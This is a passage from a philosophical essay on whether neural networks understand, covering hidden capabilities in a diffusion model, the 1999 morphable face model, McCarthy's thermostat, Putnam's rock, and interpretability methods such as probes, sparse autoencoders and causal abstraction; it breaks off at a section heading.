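Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, separated the two kinds of manipulation by watching a small diffusion model during training. They trained it on large red, large blue and small red circles and tested it on small blue ones, which it had never seen. The prompts were numbers for colour and size instead of words. They treated colour and size as the axes of a "concept space", with each kind of circle at a corner, and used a trained classifier to plot where the model's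 pictures fell as training went on.

At first, a request for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the familiar kinds, such as a large blue circle. Later the plotted path turned sharply towards the missing corner. Some training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly on request after about 8,000 training steps, and others never managed it. At intervals Park and colleagues also tried an intervention on the vector h into which the network converts the prompt:

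h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

Here h_blue and h_large are the components of h along the directions for blue and large. With this adjustment, every run could draw small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. None of the methods tested worked before then.

Between those two points, an investigator could make the network draw something new by manipulating its internal representation, but could not yet do so with an ordinary prompt. Park and colleagues compare this with the distinction between competence and performance. A bilingual person who rarely speaks her second language is still competent in it. They also took the part of the network that processes prompts from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier versions of the same network. The transplant began to work at about the same point in training as the intervention had. This suggests that the network learned to draw size and colour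 independently before it learned to connect its prompts to that ability.

The ability was perhaps less hidden than the title implies. An exaggerated prompt, asking for a much purer blue than any in the training data, worked as early as the internal edit did. Such a prompt is an ordinary input with unusual numbers, so using it doesn't require changing anything inside the network. The researchers also tried several strengths of each intervention, so they were still contributing some of the skill.

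Poor labels can delay the connection. In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from a share of the captions for red triangles. As that share grew, prompts for a blue triangle, which was not in the training data, produced blue triangles, then purple ones, then red ones. With half the captions affected, an exaggerated prompt still produced blue triangles after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts failed in three of five runs after 2,000. A model can therefore mix concepts in its output while separating them better internally, and testing with ordinary prompts alone would miss this.

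Circles and triangles are much simpler than faces, and Park and colleagues say that their setup is simple and their data mostly synthetic. They also repeated the test on small photographs of celebrities. They trained one model on images of men with and without hats, and of women without hats. After two million training steps, it still drew mostly bareheaded women when asked for a woman in a hat, but an intervention could produce the hat from about 500,000 steps. By the manipulability definition, this model has a representation of hats that it cannot yet use reliably when asked for a woman in a hat. A model that could do so would understand more about hats, even if both models had the same internal direction for hats.

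## A statistical face model and a thermostat: does the definition admit too much?

In 1999, a program with no neural network in it could take a photograph of a face and make the person smile, frown or put on weight. It did this by adding one list of numbers to another, as the neural generators do. If the smile is evidence that a generator understands smiling, it seems to be evidence about the older program too, and few people would say that a piece of linear algebra understands smiles. Critics conclude that the manipulability definition asks for too little. Their argument, the permissiveness objection, goes like this:

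1. By the manipulability definition, a system understands something if it has a representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways.
2. Some very simple systems have such representations.
3. Those systems understand nothing.
4. So the definition is too weak.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the definition unchanged has to reject one of them. The premise that simple systems have such representations is the easiest to check, because we know exactly how those systems work.

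### Two hundred scanned heads

*A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (Blanz and Vetter, 1999) introduced the program, called a morphable model. *Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model* (Blanz and Vetter, 2003) explains its construction in more detail. Blanz and Vetter scanned the heads of 100 men and 100 women with a laser, which recorded the position and colour of the skin at 512 heights and 512 angles around each head.

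Blanz and Vetter then had to make the heads comparable. The thousandth number in each list must describe the same spot on every face, such as the tip of the nose, or averaging two faces will mix one person's nose with another's cheek. They used one head, a mesh of 75,972 points, as a reference and adapted a method for tracking movement between video frames to find the matching points on all the others. Each head's shape became a list S of 227,916 numbers, three coordinates for each point, and its colouring became another list of the same length.

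Principal component analysis finds the ways in which such lists vary most. It subtracts the average head s̄ from every head and looks for the direction along which the remainders are most spread out. It then looks for the direction of greatest spread at right angles to that one, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

C = (1/m) Σ (Sᵢ − s̄)(Sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ

where m is the number of heads. The eigenvalue that goes with each direction is the variance along it.

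Suppose a face had only two measurements, width and length, and four faces differed from the average by (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) millimetres. Wider faces here tend to be longer. The analysis produces one direction along which width and length increase together, with a variance of 4.5, and another along which one increases as the other decreases, with a variance of 0.5. A single number for overall size therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the variation.

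With 200 heads there are at most 199 directions, and the model makes the shape of a face by adding some amount of each to the average:

S = s̄ + α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₁₉₉s₁₉₉

The list of α's does the same job as a generator's latent vector. If researchers train a neural network without the non-linear function σ to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, it learns the same space, though perhaps with different axes. So it would be odd if understanding depended entirely on whether a system was a neural network or "just statistics".

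Wilkenfeld's later account of understanding requires compression, and whether the model compresses anything depends on which heads it describes. The full model saves no space on the 200 scanned heads, because the average and the 199 directions are 200 lists of numbers, as many as there were scans. But it can approximate the shape of a new face with 199 numbers instead of 227,916.

### A slider made from ratings

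To make a slider for body weight, a user rates the example faces for how heavy they look. The model multiplies each face's departure from the average by its rating μᵢ and adds up the results:

Δ = Σ μᵢ(Sᵢ − s̄)

Adding a multiple of Δ to a new face makes it look heavier, and subtracting one makes it look thinner. If the ratings are +1 for the 100 women and −1 for the 100 men, Δ is 100 times the difference between the average female face and the average male face. A generator's attribute vector comes from the same subtraction. The program in *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* could also use what it had learned from ratings to classify new faces.

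An even simpler method for expressions was to scan one person smiling and not smiling, then subtract one scan from the other. Whatever is peculiar to that person's face cancels out, so the result can't include the femininity that was mixed into an early neural smile vector, but it gives everyone the same person's smile. Attributes learned from ratings of different people can still be mixed with other traits, since heavier people may also be taller or more often male. A decade later, Amberg, Paysan and Vetter (2009) built a system on a morphable model that let users change some attributes, such as weight, while holding others fixed.

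The old model offers the same kind of slider as a neural generator, with some of the same problems. It can also adjust its own representation to fit a particular photograph, which the plain generators in the previous section could not do without help. A user marks about seven points, such as the corners of the eyes. The program starts from the average face, draws it, compares the drawing with the photograph, and changes the α's and its estimates of the pose, lighting and camera to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the two match. It can then turn the head or move the light to work out how the person would look from another angle or under different lighting.

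The morphable model is useful for recognising faces. Blanz and Vetter identified people by comparing the α's from different photographs, and tested the method on more than 6,000 pictures. In a 2002 trial of ten other face-recognition systems, nine did substantially better on faces turned away from the camera when the model generated new views of those faces.

The equation for S does none of this by itself. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying whether a claim of understanding is about a trained model alone, a model with access to tools, or a combination that includes a person. Together with its fitting program, the equation has a representation of a face, modifies it, and gets useful answers from it about that face. This combination comes closer to satisfying Wilkenfeld's clauses than a generator whose user does all the adding.

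### The thermostat and the pocket calculator

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", brought the thermostat into this debate. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considers one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. John Searle, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), calls this his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for computers.

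McCarthy admitted he was partly being provocative. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict or repair the machine. People who cite his thermostat tend to leave out that he did not go as far as ascribing understanding to it. He wrote that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold without our having to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the sentence's internal structure is part of our language, not the thermostat's.

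The thermostat has a representation in the sense used here, but it is less clear that it manipulates that representation, as the manipulability definition requires. Its sensor carries information about the room's temperature, the thermostat uses the sensor for that reason, and a lamp placed too close will make the reading wrong. Turning the dial changes the goal but leaves the representation of the temperature as it was. Someone could shut off the heating by warming the sensor with a hand, but then the person is manipulating the representation, which the thermostat can't do itself. Excluding the thermostat on these grounds would also exclude a generator that produces a smiling face only when a researcher adds the vector, so defenders of neural networks can't rely on this argument without giving up much of the evidence from faces.

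The pocket calculator makes the objection harder to answer because it manipulates its internal representations itself. When someone types 7 × 8, it transforms its internal states for 7 and 8 into a state for 56. It can do this for roughly ten quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, far too many for a look-up table, so it must be using a general procedure. It also multiplies more reliably than any mathematician. But it can't tell whether a problem about sharing apples calls for multiplication or division, or notice that an answer is absurd because somebody typed an extra zero.

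Some simple systems therefore have useful, manipulable representations. The thermostat is debatable, but the calculator and the face model seem to meet the requirement about as well as a neural generator does.

### Whether "a very little" means anything

The boldest response is to accept that these devices understand, but only very slightly. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) provides the best case for this, although it is about belief. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. A thermostat barely qualifies. Dennett says it has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism could instead be connected to a water tank to regulate its level or to a train to regulate its speed.

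Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye to see people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that if it is in Winnipeg in December, it is probably somewhere cold. It chooses its own fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being reorganised, and makes it more natural to say that its states are about heat and this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which a real representation of the world appears. The difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though an enormous one.

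Even if he is right about representation, understanding could still have a minimum. An airliner taxiing at walking pace already has a little lift, because lift increases with speed from zero upwards, but it isn't flying at all. It flies only when it has enough lift to support its weight, and only then can we ask how high it is flying. Understanding could likewise have degrees only above a minimum, even if the representations it depends on have degrees from zero upwards. In that case the calculator would have an ingredient of understanding but still understand nothing.

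Even if the simplest devices do have some understanding, "a very little" has to mean something. It can at least rank one device against another. A thermostat that could detect a stuck valve would understand heating better than McCarthy's, and Dennett's would understand it better still. But the ranking has no unit and covers only devices with the same subject, so nobody can say whether a thermostat understands temperature more or less than a calculator understands multiplication.

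McCarthy's own test reveals a further difficulty. When we say that a child understands a little French, we expect her to follow a few phrases, ask about others, and know more by next summer. Saying the same of a thermostat supports none of these expectations. The words don't express the same information about the machine as about a person, so by McCarthy's standard the ascription isn't legitimate unless we first explain that we mean much less by it. A defender of the graded view can do that and remain consistent, but "the network understands a little" then becomes a much weaker claim than most people will take it to be.

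### A threshold that moves

A more moderate response is that understanding comes in degrees but, as in Kelp's contextual account, we should say outright that a system understands only if it passes a threshold set by the task at hand. This explains why the critic's third premise sounds true. We usually measure understanding against what people can do, and a thermostat falls so far short that we can fairly say it understands nothing, much as we can say there's no milk when a few drops are left in the carton.

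The threshold for understanding can be very low, even for people. Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he was late home because a meeting ran long. She understands why he was late, though she could add almost nothing to what he told her. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better because she can say what makes them run over and how he probably felt.

But if the threshold depends only on the task, simple devices pass it too. A thermostat succeeds nearly every time at keeping a room at 20 degrees. A calculator multiplies large numbers correctly more often than the professor does, so we would have to say in that context that the calculator understands multiplication and the professor perhaps doesn't. To avoid this, the threshold must depend on the range of things a system can do, as well as how reliably it does one of them. The daughter passes because she can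 do a great deal with the little she has heard, such as deciding whether to be cross or asking whether there is another meeting tomorrow. So the contextual reply correctly describes how we talk, but it must be supplemented with some list of what understanding involves.

### What else one might require

Philosophers and engineers have suggested many additions to the definition. The table compares how the devices do on five that come up often. The face model's column covers the model together with its fitting program.

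| Requirement | Thermostat | Calculator | Face model | Image generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of use | One | Arithmetic only | Drawing, editing, recognising, relighting | Drawing and editing |
| Links to other concepts | None | Only between numbers | Light, pose and camera, supplied by programmers | Some, learned from pictures and captions |
| Transfer to new cases | Other rooms | Any numbers that fit | Strangers' faces | New faces; new combinations less reliably |
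| Detection of errors | None | Division by zero, overflow | Measures its mismatch with a photograph | Little without outside tests |
| Learning | None | None | From 200 scans, then stops | From many pictures, then usually stops |

The table is a problem for anyone who wants the definition to include neural networks but exclude the face model. The old model transfers fairly well. Of the 200 people scanned, one was Asian and the rest were white, but Blanz and Vetter found that the model seemed to work well on much more varied photographs. They expected a more diverse set of scans to improve it. The model is also arguably better at detecting errors than an image generator, because it compares its drawing with the photograph and corrects the drawing. But this check is narrow, since the program would still look for the best-fitting human face if given a photograph of a dog.

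Error detection still has a good claim to be on the list. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he wondered whether a thermostat had a false belief, but the cause turned out to be a stuck valve. The system couldn't stop the hot water and didn't detect the failure. McCarthy wanted a system that would detect whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they hadn't. That would improve its grasp of heating. Learning is less convincing as a requirement. A person who loses the ability to form new memories can still understand calculus, so continued learning looks more like a way of getting understanding than a part of it.

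The remaining requirement is links to other concepts, and here the image generators do have an advantage. The smile in the morphable model is a movement of points on a surface that isn't connected to anything else, including jokes, weddings and the word "smile". A model that draws pictures from captions has had to connect smiles with all three, at least well enough to produce a suitable picture, and the church generator that didn't put a door in the sky had learned how doors go with walls. Dennett's improved thermostat suggests that such links matter because the more connections a state has, the fewer other things it could be about. So there is a reason for the requirement besides keeping thermostats out. But links accumulate one at a time, so the requirement gives us a better scale but not the minimum that the critic wants.

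The philosopher Bennett proposes a different criterion, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Roughly, we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that no single mechanical explanation covers. A dog may chase a rabbit in countless ways, and "it will go after that rabbit somehow" covers them all. A thermostat switches on by the same simple mechanism every time, so attributing beliefs to it explains nothing more. The condition excludes the thermostat, and probably the calculator. It is harder to apply to a neural network, which is a single mathematical function that nobody can follow from end to end.

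Whether we can explain how a system works shouldn't decide whether it understands. Dennett discusses an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people as easily as engineers predict thermostats. People would still have beliefs if such Martians existed. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real if they saw only particles. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way. By the same reasoning, a network that understands wouldn't stop understanding if somebody explained how it worked, and our inability to explain it now isn't evidence that it understands.

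### Only minds

One can also keep the word "mental" in the definition from *Understanding as representation manipulability*. Wilkenfeld remarks in his later paper that people who try to build computers that understand are usually trying to mimic human understanding. Restricting the definition to minds excludes the thermostat, the calculator and the face model, but it also excludes every neural network. Saying that a network can't understand because it has no mind begs the question, unless somebody can say which feature of minds understanding requires.

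Experience is the requirement people usually propose adding. A reader of Robert Wright's newsletter Nonzero argued that if we separate understanding from experience, we may as well say that a thermostat understands when to turn the heat on, or that a gun understands how to fire. Wright replied that a way of representing meanings is one element of understanding, and that there is little point in discussing whether AI systems understand if the word implies experience. The manipulability definition already excludes the gun, which has no internal state that it uses because of the information the state carries. The thermostat is a better example, but we can explain what it is missing by its single use and lack of connections, so it gives us no particular reason to add experience.

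McCarthy would have refused the restriction for a different reason. He ascribed mental qualities to machines one at a time, because he thought that machines had "rather varied little minds", and he declined in advance to answer anyone who said that a machine must also do X before it could have any mental qualities. That approach suits the calculator, which is very good at transforming numbers but can't tell when to do it. It would also suit a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. She needs to know which of these things the model can do, and she couldn't learn that from being told it has no mind.

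## A rock and an untrained network: reading a representation into anything

A more radical worry than the one about calculators is that an observer can find representations in anything by choosing which physical state stands for what. If so, even a rock has a representation of chess, and the manipulability definition excludes nothing. The worry comes from the philosophy of mind, but it is now a practical problem for people who study neural networks, because they also have to choose how to map a network's activations to what they are supposed to represent.

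### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state comes next. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object realises every such machine. He was attacking a view he had once held, that having a mind means going through the right pattern of states, whatever one is made of. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) says that early accounts of what it takes to run a program required only a mapping from physical states to the program's states under which the physical changes match the program's. Putnam's argument relies on such a mapping being easy to find.

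Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that is warming up in the morning sun.

| Time | Temperature of the rock | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 12.0° | A | P |
| 9:01 | 12.1° | B | Q |
| 9:02 | 12.3° | A | R |
| 9:03 | 12.6° | B | P |

We let A mean "12.0 or 12.3 degrees" and B mean "12.1 or 12.6 degrees". The rock then goes from A to B to A to B, just as the machine does. With other labels, the same four minutes of warming realise a machine that cycles through three states. This works for any number of steps as long as the rock is never in exactly the same state twice. Putnam argued that it never is, because changing outside influences, such as gravity and radiation, always alter its microscopic state.

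His result is weaker for machines with inputs and outputs. A rock doesn't answer questions, so nobody can read a question-answering machine into it this way. But if an object does give the right answers, the same method lets us credit it with any inner workings that would have produced them. This weaker result is the one that matters for neural networks, because they do give answers.

John Searle made a similar point in 1990 about the wall behind him. If the wall is big enough, he said, some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so by the usual definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. He allowed that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought observers would still be assigning computation to physical objects rather than discovering it in them.

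### Transitions that did not occur

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a machine's rule, such as "A is followed by B", has to hold whenever the object is in A, including in situations that never arise. If a cloud had covered the sun at 9:02, the rock would have cooled from 12.3 to 12.2 degrees, a temperature with no label. A would not have led to B, whereas a real two-state switch would have gone from A to B whatever the weather. The labels describe what the rock did on one particular morning and can't be used to predict what it would do on any other.

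Chalmers conceded that this requirement is not enough by itself. An object with a reliable internal clock and a dial with enough positions can meet it for any machine without inputs, because we can attach the labels to combinations of time and dial position. He therefore also required the object to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the machine's state, with matching causal relations among them. This added requirement rules out the rock and almost certainly the wall.

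But what counts as a part is not always obvious. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that receives four bits. One part, B₁, records whether the first two bits match, and another, B₂, records whether the last two match. The output records whether B₁ and B₂ agree. In a second circuit, D₁ does the same as B₁, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies D₂. No single part of this circuit records whether the last two bits match. However, they match exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree, and if we treat "whether D₁ and D₂ agree" as a part, the second circuit becomes the first, even under interventions. So whether the second circuit represents the match depends on which made-up parts we accept. Geiger and colleagues warn that if we accept too many, we will also accept too many claims about what systems represent.

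### Probes that do the work themselves

Researchers who look for a representation in a network usually find the mapping by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property.

Activations often preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful probe can work out a property from scratch. A good cat detector can tell from an image file whether the picture shows a cat, but that doesn't mean the file has a concept of cats.

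In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking probes with a control task. It keeps the words but gives each one an arbitrary label, so that a probe can get the labels right only by memorising them. If a probe does well on the arbitrary labels, its success with the real ones is weak evidence, because it may have memorised those too. They recommended probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a good reason for this. The rest of the network presumably doesn't get at the information by memorising a separate answer for each word, so a probe that does so is a poor stand-in for the rest of the network. But a control task tests only the probe, and the network may not use what the probe has found even when the probe passes.

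### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders, which supply the directions for some of the image sliders described earlier, seem safer because researchers don't choose which property to look for in advance. The autoencoders break activations down into features, and researchers then check whether the features make sense. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with versions that had random parameters.

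To score each feature, Heap and colleagues had a language model describe it from examples of text in which the feature was active. The language model then used the description to try to distinguish text with the active words correctly marked from text with the wrong words marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. When they instead replaced each word's vector with new noise every time the word occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

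That last result suggests why a random network can have readable features. Such a network still turns the same word into the same vector each time, so a feature can respond to a single word and no others, and "active on the word Tuesday" is an easy description to write and check. The activations carry information about which word came in, whereas the observer of the rock invents the information. But the network has no ability that depends on this information.

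In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words, while the random models' features stayed tied to one or a few, a difference the scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random versions of the smaller models, and they cite earlier work on chess in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. So their result doesn't discredit sparse autoencoders, but a readable feature is not evidence of learning until someone has run the same procedure on a random network.

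### Matching any network to any algorithm

Changing a network's activations and watching the output should be a stricter test than reading them, since it at least shows that the activations affect the output. Researchers often do this with a method called causal abstraction. They start with an algorithm that might describe what the network does and choose one of its intermediate steps. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. In the base run, they replace the activations thought to hold the result of that step with those from the source run, then let the network finish. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts for nearly every pair of inputs, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

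Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of items are either both matched or both unmatched. In the base input both pairs match, so the answer is "true". In the source input the first pair doesn't match. If we copy only the source's result for "does the first pair match?" into the base run, the algorithm's answer becomes "false", and the network's should too.

The step may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first translate the activations h into new coordinates with a reversible mapping φ, copy some coordinates, and translate back:

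h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

In most studies φ is linear, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible mapping at all, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are.
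- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network is big enough for its neurons to follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof resembles Putnam's labelling of the rock. It uses a φ for which each coordinate identifies the whole activation vector it came from. Copying one coordinate from another run then produces a combination of coordinates that identify different activation vectors. No ordinary input produces such a combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation vector, and the proof maps it to one for which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. The right answers are therefore built into the mapping, and the network only has to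 be capable of giving them.

The fifth assumption limits "any network" to networks that get the same answers as the algorithm, so the theorem closely resembles Putnam's result for machines with inputs and outputs. But the experiments also included networks that could not do the task at all.

In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues had language models complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". As an intermediate step, the algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second. The experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. When φ was itself a neural network, the researchers could match the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer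 φ gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, including before the first step. A linear φ gave a good match only once the model performed the task well.

They also trained a small network to compare pairs of items. With linear mappings, the comparison of the first pair seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which would suggest where the network makes the comparison. With non-linear mappings, this difference disappeared. Even before training, the network matched the algorithm in over 80 per cent of cases.

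### Names that the mapping had never met

A mapping can exist without anyone being able to learn it. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm for the pairs task whose intermediate step copies the first item. The theorem implies that a perfect match exists if the assumptions hold, but in practice the match stayed at about 50 per cent. When they trained the mapping on only 1,000 examples, it matched over 99 per cent of those same examples, apparently by memorising them. With 1.28 million, it never got above 55 per cent, even on the examples it was trained on.

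The experiment with Juana and Kristi had a similar weakness. The test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that were not in training, they could no longer find a working mapping for the untrained model. For the trained model, a non-linear mapping still matched perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well.

This experiment applies Chalmers's requirement. A mapping that works only for the names used to build it is like the labels for one morning's temperatures. If it also works for new names, it must rely on something in the network that treats names alike. The theorem is therefore less alarming than it sounds, provided that researchers test their mappings on cases that differ from the training cases in the right way. New sentences were not different enough, which researchers could discover only by trying new names.

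### Trouble with linear mappings

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to hold a long list of answers. One objection is that some networks seem to store things non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, so allowing only linear mappings would miss real representations.

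In the other reply, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear mappings can also produce false matches. The reply isn't independent, because the team includes several of the people who proved the theorem. They start with an imaginary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Somebody adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but can't affect anything, because it isn't connected to anything later in the network. A linear mapping can still make it seem that gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

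Two coordinates are enough to see how. Let the first be the idle gender neuron and the second be the one that controls the verb, where a negative value means singular. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), both singular. Now suppose the mapping picks out the diagonal direction, halfway between the two coordinates, and we copy the position along that diagonal from "the woman" to "the man". The two vectors differ by (4, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (2, 2):

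(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now positive, so the model makes the verb plural. The mapping moved the information from a neuron that has no effect on the output to one that does.

They got much the same result from a real Pythia model with about a billion parameters. That result is harmless in itself, because nobody would seriously propose that English verbs agree with gender, but the case of addition is more troubling. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and other researchers had suggested that it might carry the one, as children learn to. The team found a linear mapping that appeared to locate this step. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should turn the answer from 91 into 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions the mapping had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent. They could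 also use the same information to change answers by amounts other than ten, which ordinary carrying would not do.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that the mapping had joined two unrelated things. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They also have no exact definition of when two directions are unrelated. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry affects the tens digit, so in that case they have to rely on the experiments.

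### Harding's three tests

Harding's proposal is more systematic. She takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept for an internal state to represent a property, and pairs each with something one can do to a network. The conditions correspond closely to the three parts of the definition of representation used here.

The first condition is information, and a successful probe is enough to establish it. The second is use. To test it, a researcher alters the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. If the network then does its task worse, it was using the information. In symbols, the alteration a must satisfy

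H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every suitable probe g, where H measures how uncertain the probe's prediction is. The third condition is that misrepresentation must be possible. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher shifts the activations so that the probes now indicate a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the model then accepts the sentence, it had misrepresented the word.

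Deleting dimensions in Llama was an informal version of the test for use, and the supposed carrying step nearly failed it. The random Pythia models would pass the test for information but can't pass the test for use, because they do no task that could get worse. The rock fails even the test for information, because we can infer something about the morning from its temperature but nothing about a two-state machine.

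In practice, no one can carry out the tests exactly as stated, because an alteration should leave endlessly many properties unchanged and no one can train every suitable probe. One standard method of deleting information removes only what a linear probe can read, so a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the information. Harding accepts that the tests will therefore be approximate and that representation will be a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what we are trying to explain. This view fits well with a graded account of understanding.

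### Whose mapping it is

Freeborn calls the links between a system's internal model and the world "bridge principles". He counts them as part of the system only if they are fixed when the system goes into use, not chosen afterwards to make it look successful. They must also run automatically and contribute to the system's own ability to get from a situation to an answer. The program that splits text into words before a language model processes it meets these conditions. A probe that a researcher trains later does not, so for Freeborn it can be evidence about what the network contains but can't be part of what the network understands.

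This excludes the labels on the rock, which we made up after seeing the temperatures. But someone could get around it by fixing the labels in advance. Suppose a box contains a rock, a thermometer, and a program that combines the rock's temperature with a chess position to produce a good move. The links are fixed, run automatically and produce answers, yet the rock contributes nothing. For such cases, Freeborn also requires that the links and the rest of the system form a single competence. A simple check is to replace the rock with a brick. If the box plays as well as before, the good moves come from the program. Heap and colleagues did the same check when they replaced a trained network with a random one.

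### Which conditions are principled

The requirements that a mapping work for new cases and that the system use the mapped state are both principled, and so is Freeborn's rule. A mapping that fails for new cases only records what has already happened. A state that doesn't affect what a system does can't explain its behavior. Freeborn's rule stops us from crediting a network with work done by the person studying it.

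The restriction to linear mappings is mostly a convenience. It makes the mapping easy to find and hard to abuse, but no one has shown that networks must represent things linearly, and linear mappings can mislead too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter limit, allowing only linear mappings that don't stretch any vector. This would block mappings that work by magnifying a faint difference, but not the diagonal trick with the gender neuron, which involves only a rotation.

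Harding's work suggests a better justification for limiting a probe's complexity. A probe stands in for the later layers of the network, so it should be about as powerful as they are. If only one linear step remains before the output, the probe should be linear, because the network could not extract anything more complicated from there. If many layers remain, a non-linear probe may be fair. The limit then follows from the requirement that the network use the representation, rather than from the researcher's taste. But Harding leaves open exactly which probes qualify, so for now researchers still have to use their judgement.

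The smile vectors from image generators do fairly well by these standards, because they work on new faces and the generator uses the latent vector to draw the picture. The researcher has therefore not read the representation of smiles into the network. By Freeborn's rule, however, a vector the researcher chose is evidence about the generator and not part of what the generator can do. The case is stronger for an image editor that follows written instructions, because the route from the words to the changed face was fixed before the user typed anything.

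## Two networks that draw the same skull

Once we know that a network has a representation of something, we still have to ask how good the representation is. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) warn against judging this by results, using the example of two networks that draw the same skull. Changing a single number in one network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing any single number in the other only spoils the picture.

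### Pictures computed one pixel at a time

Both networks take the position of a pixel and return its colour. The inputs are the coordinates x and y, the distance from the centre and a constant, and the outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running either network on every pixel produces a picture of the skull. Unlike an image generator, which draws a different face for each latent vector, each network can draw only that one picture. Its representation of the whole skull is therefore in its parameters (weights), so a researcher has to change those to change the picture.

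These networks are small enough that one can look at everything they compute. Each neuron has an activation at every pixel, so its activations also form a picture. For instance, a neuron might compute a bell curve in x that has the same height at x and −x. Any later neuron that depends on x only through this one will also be left-right symmetric.

One of the two networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the ones she liked. The program then made small random changes to the networks that drew them, sometimes adding a neuron or a connection, and showed her the next 15. She could also publish a picture for other visitors to keep breeding. People often had no target in mind. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th rounds, and looked something like a face before they looked like a skull.

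Kumar and colleagues rewrote this evolved network as an ordinary layered one that does exactly the same computation. They then gave the same layers random weights and trained them by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps. After 100,000 steps the trained network drew a practically identical skull. They did the same for a butterfly and an apple. Because the evolved and trained networks have the same layers and neurons, any difference in how they are organised must lie in the weights.

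### What one weight controls

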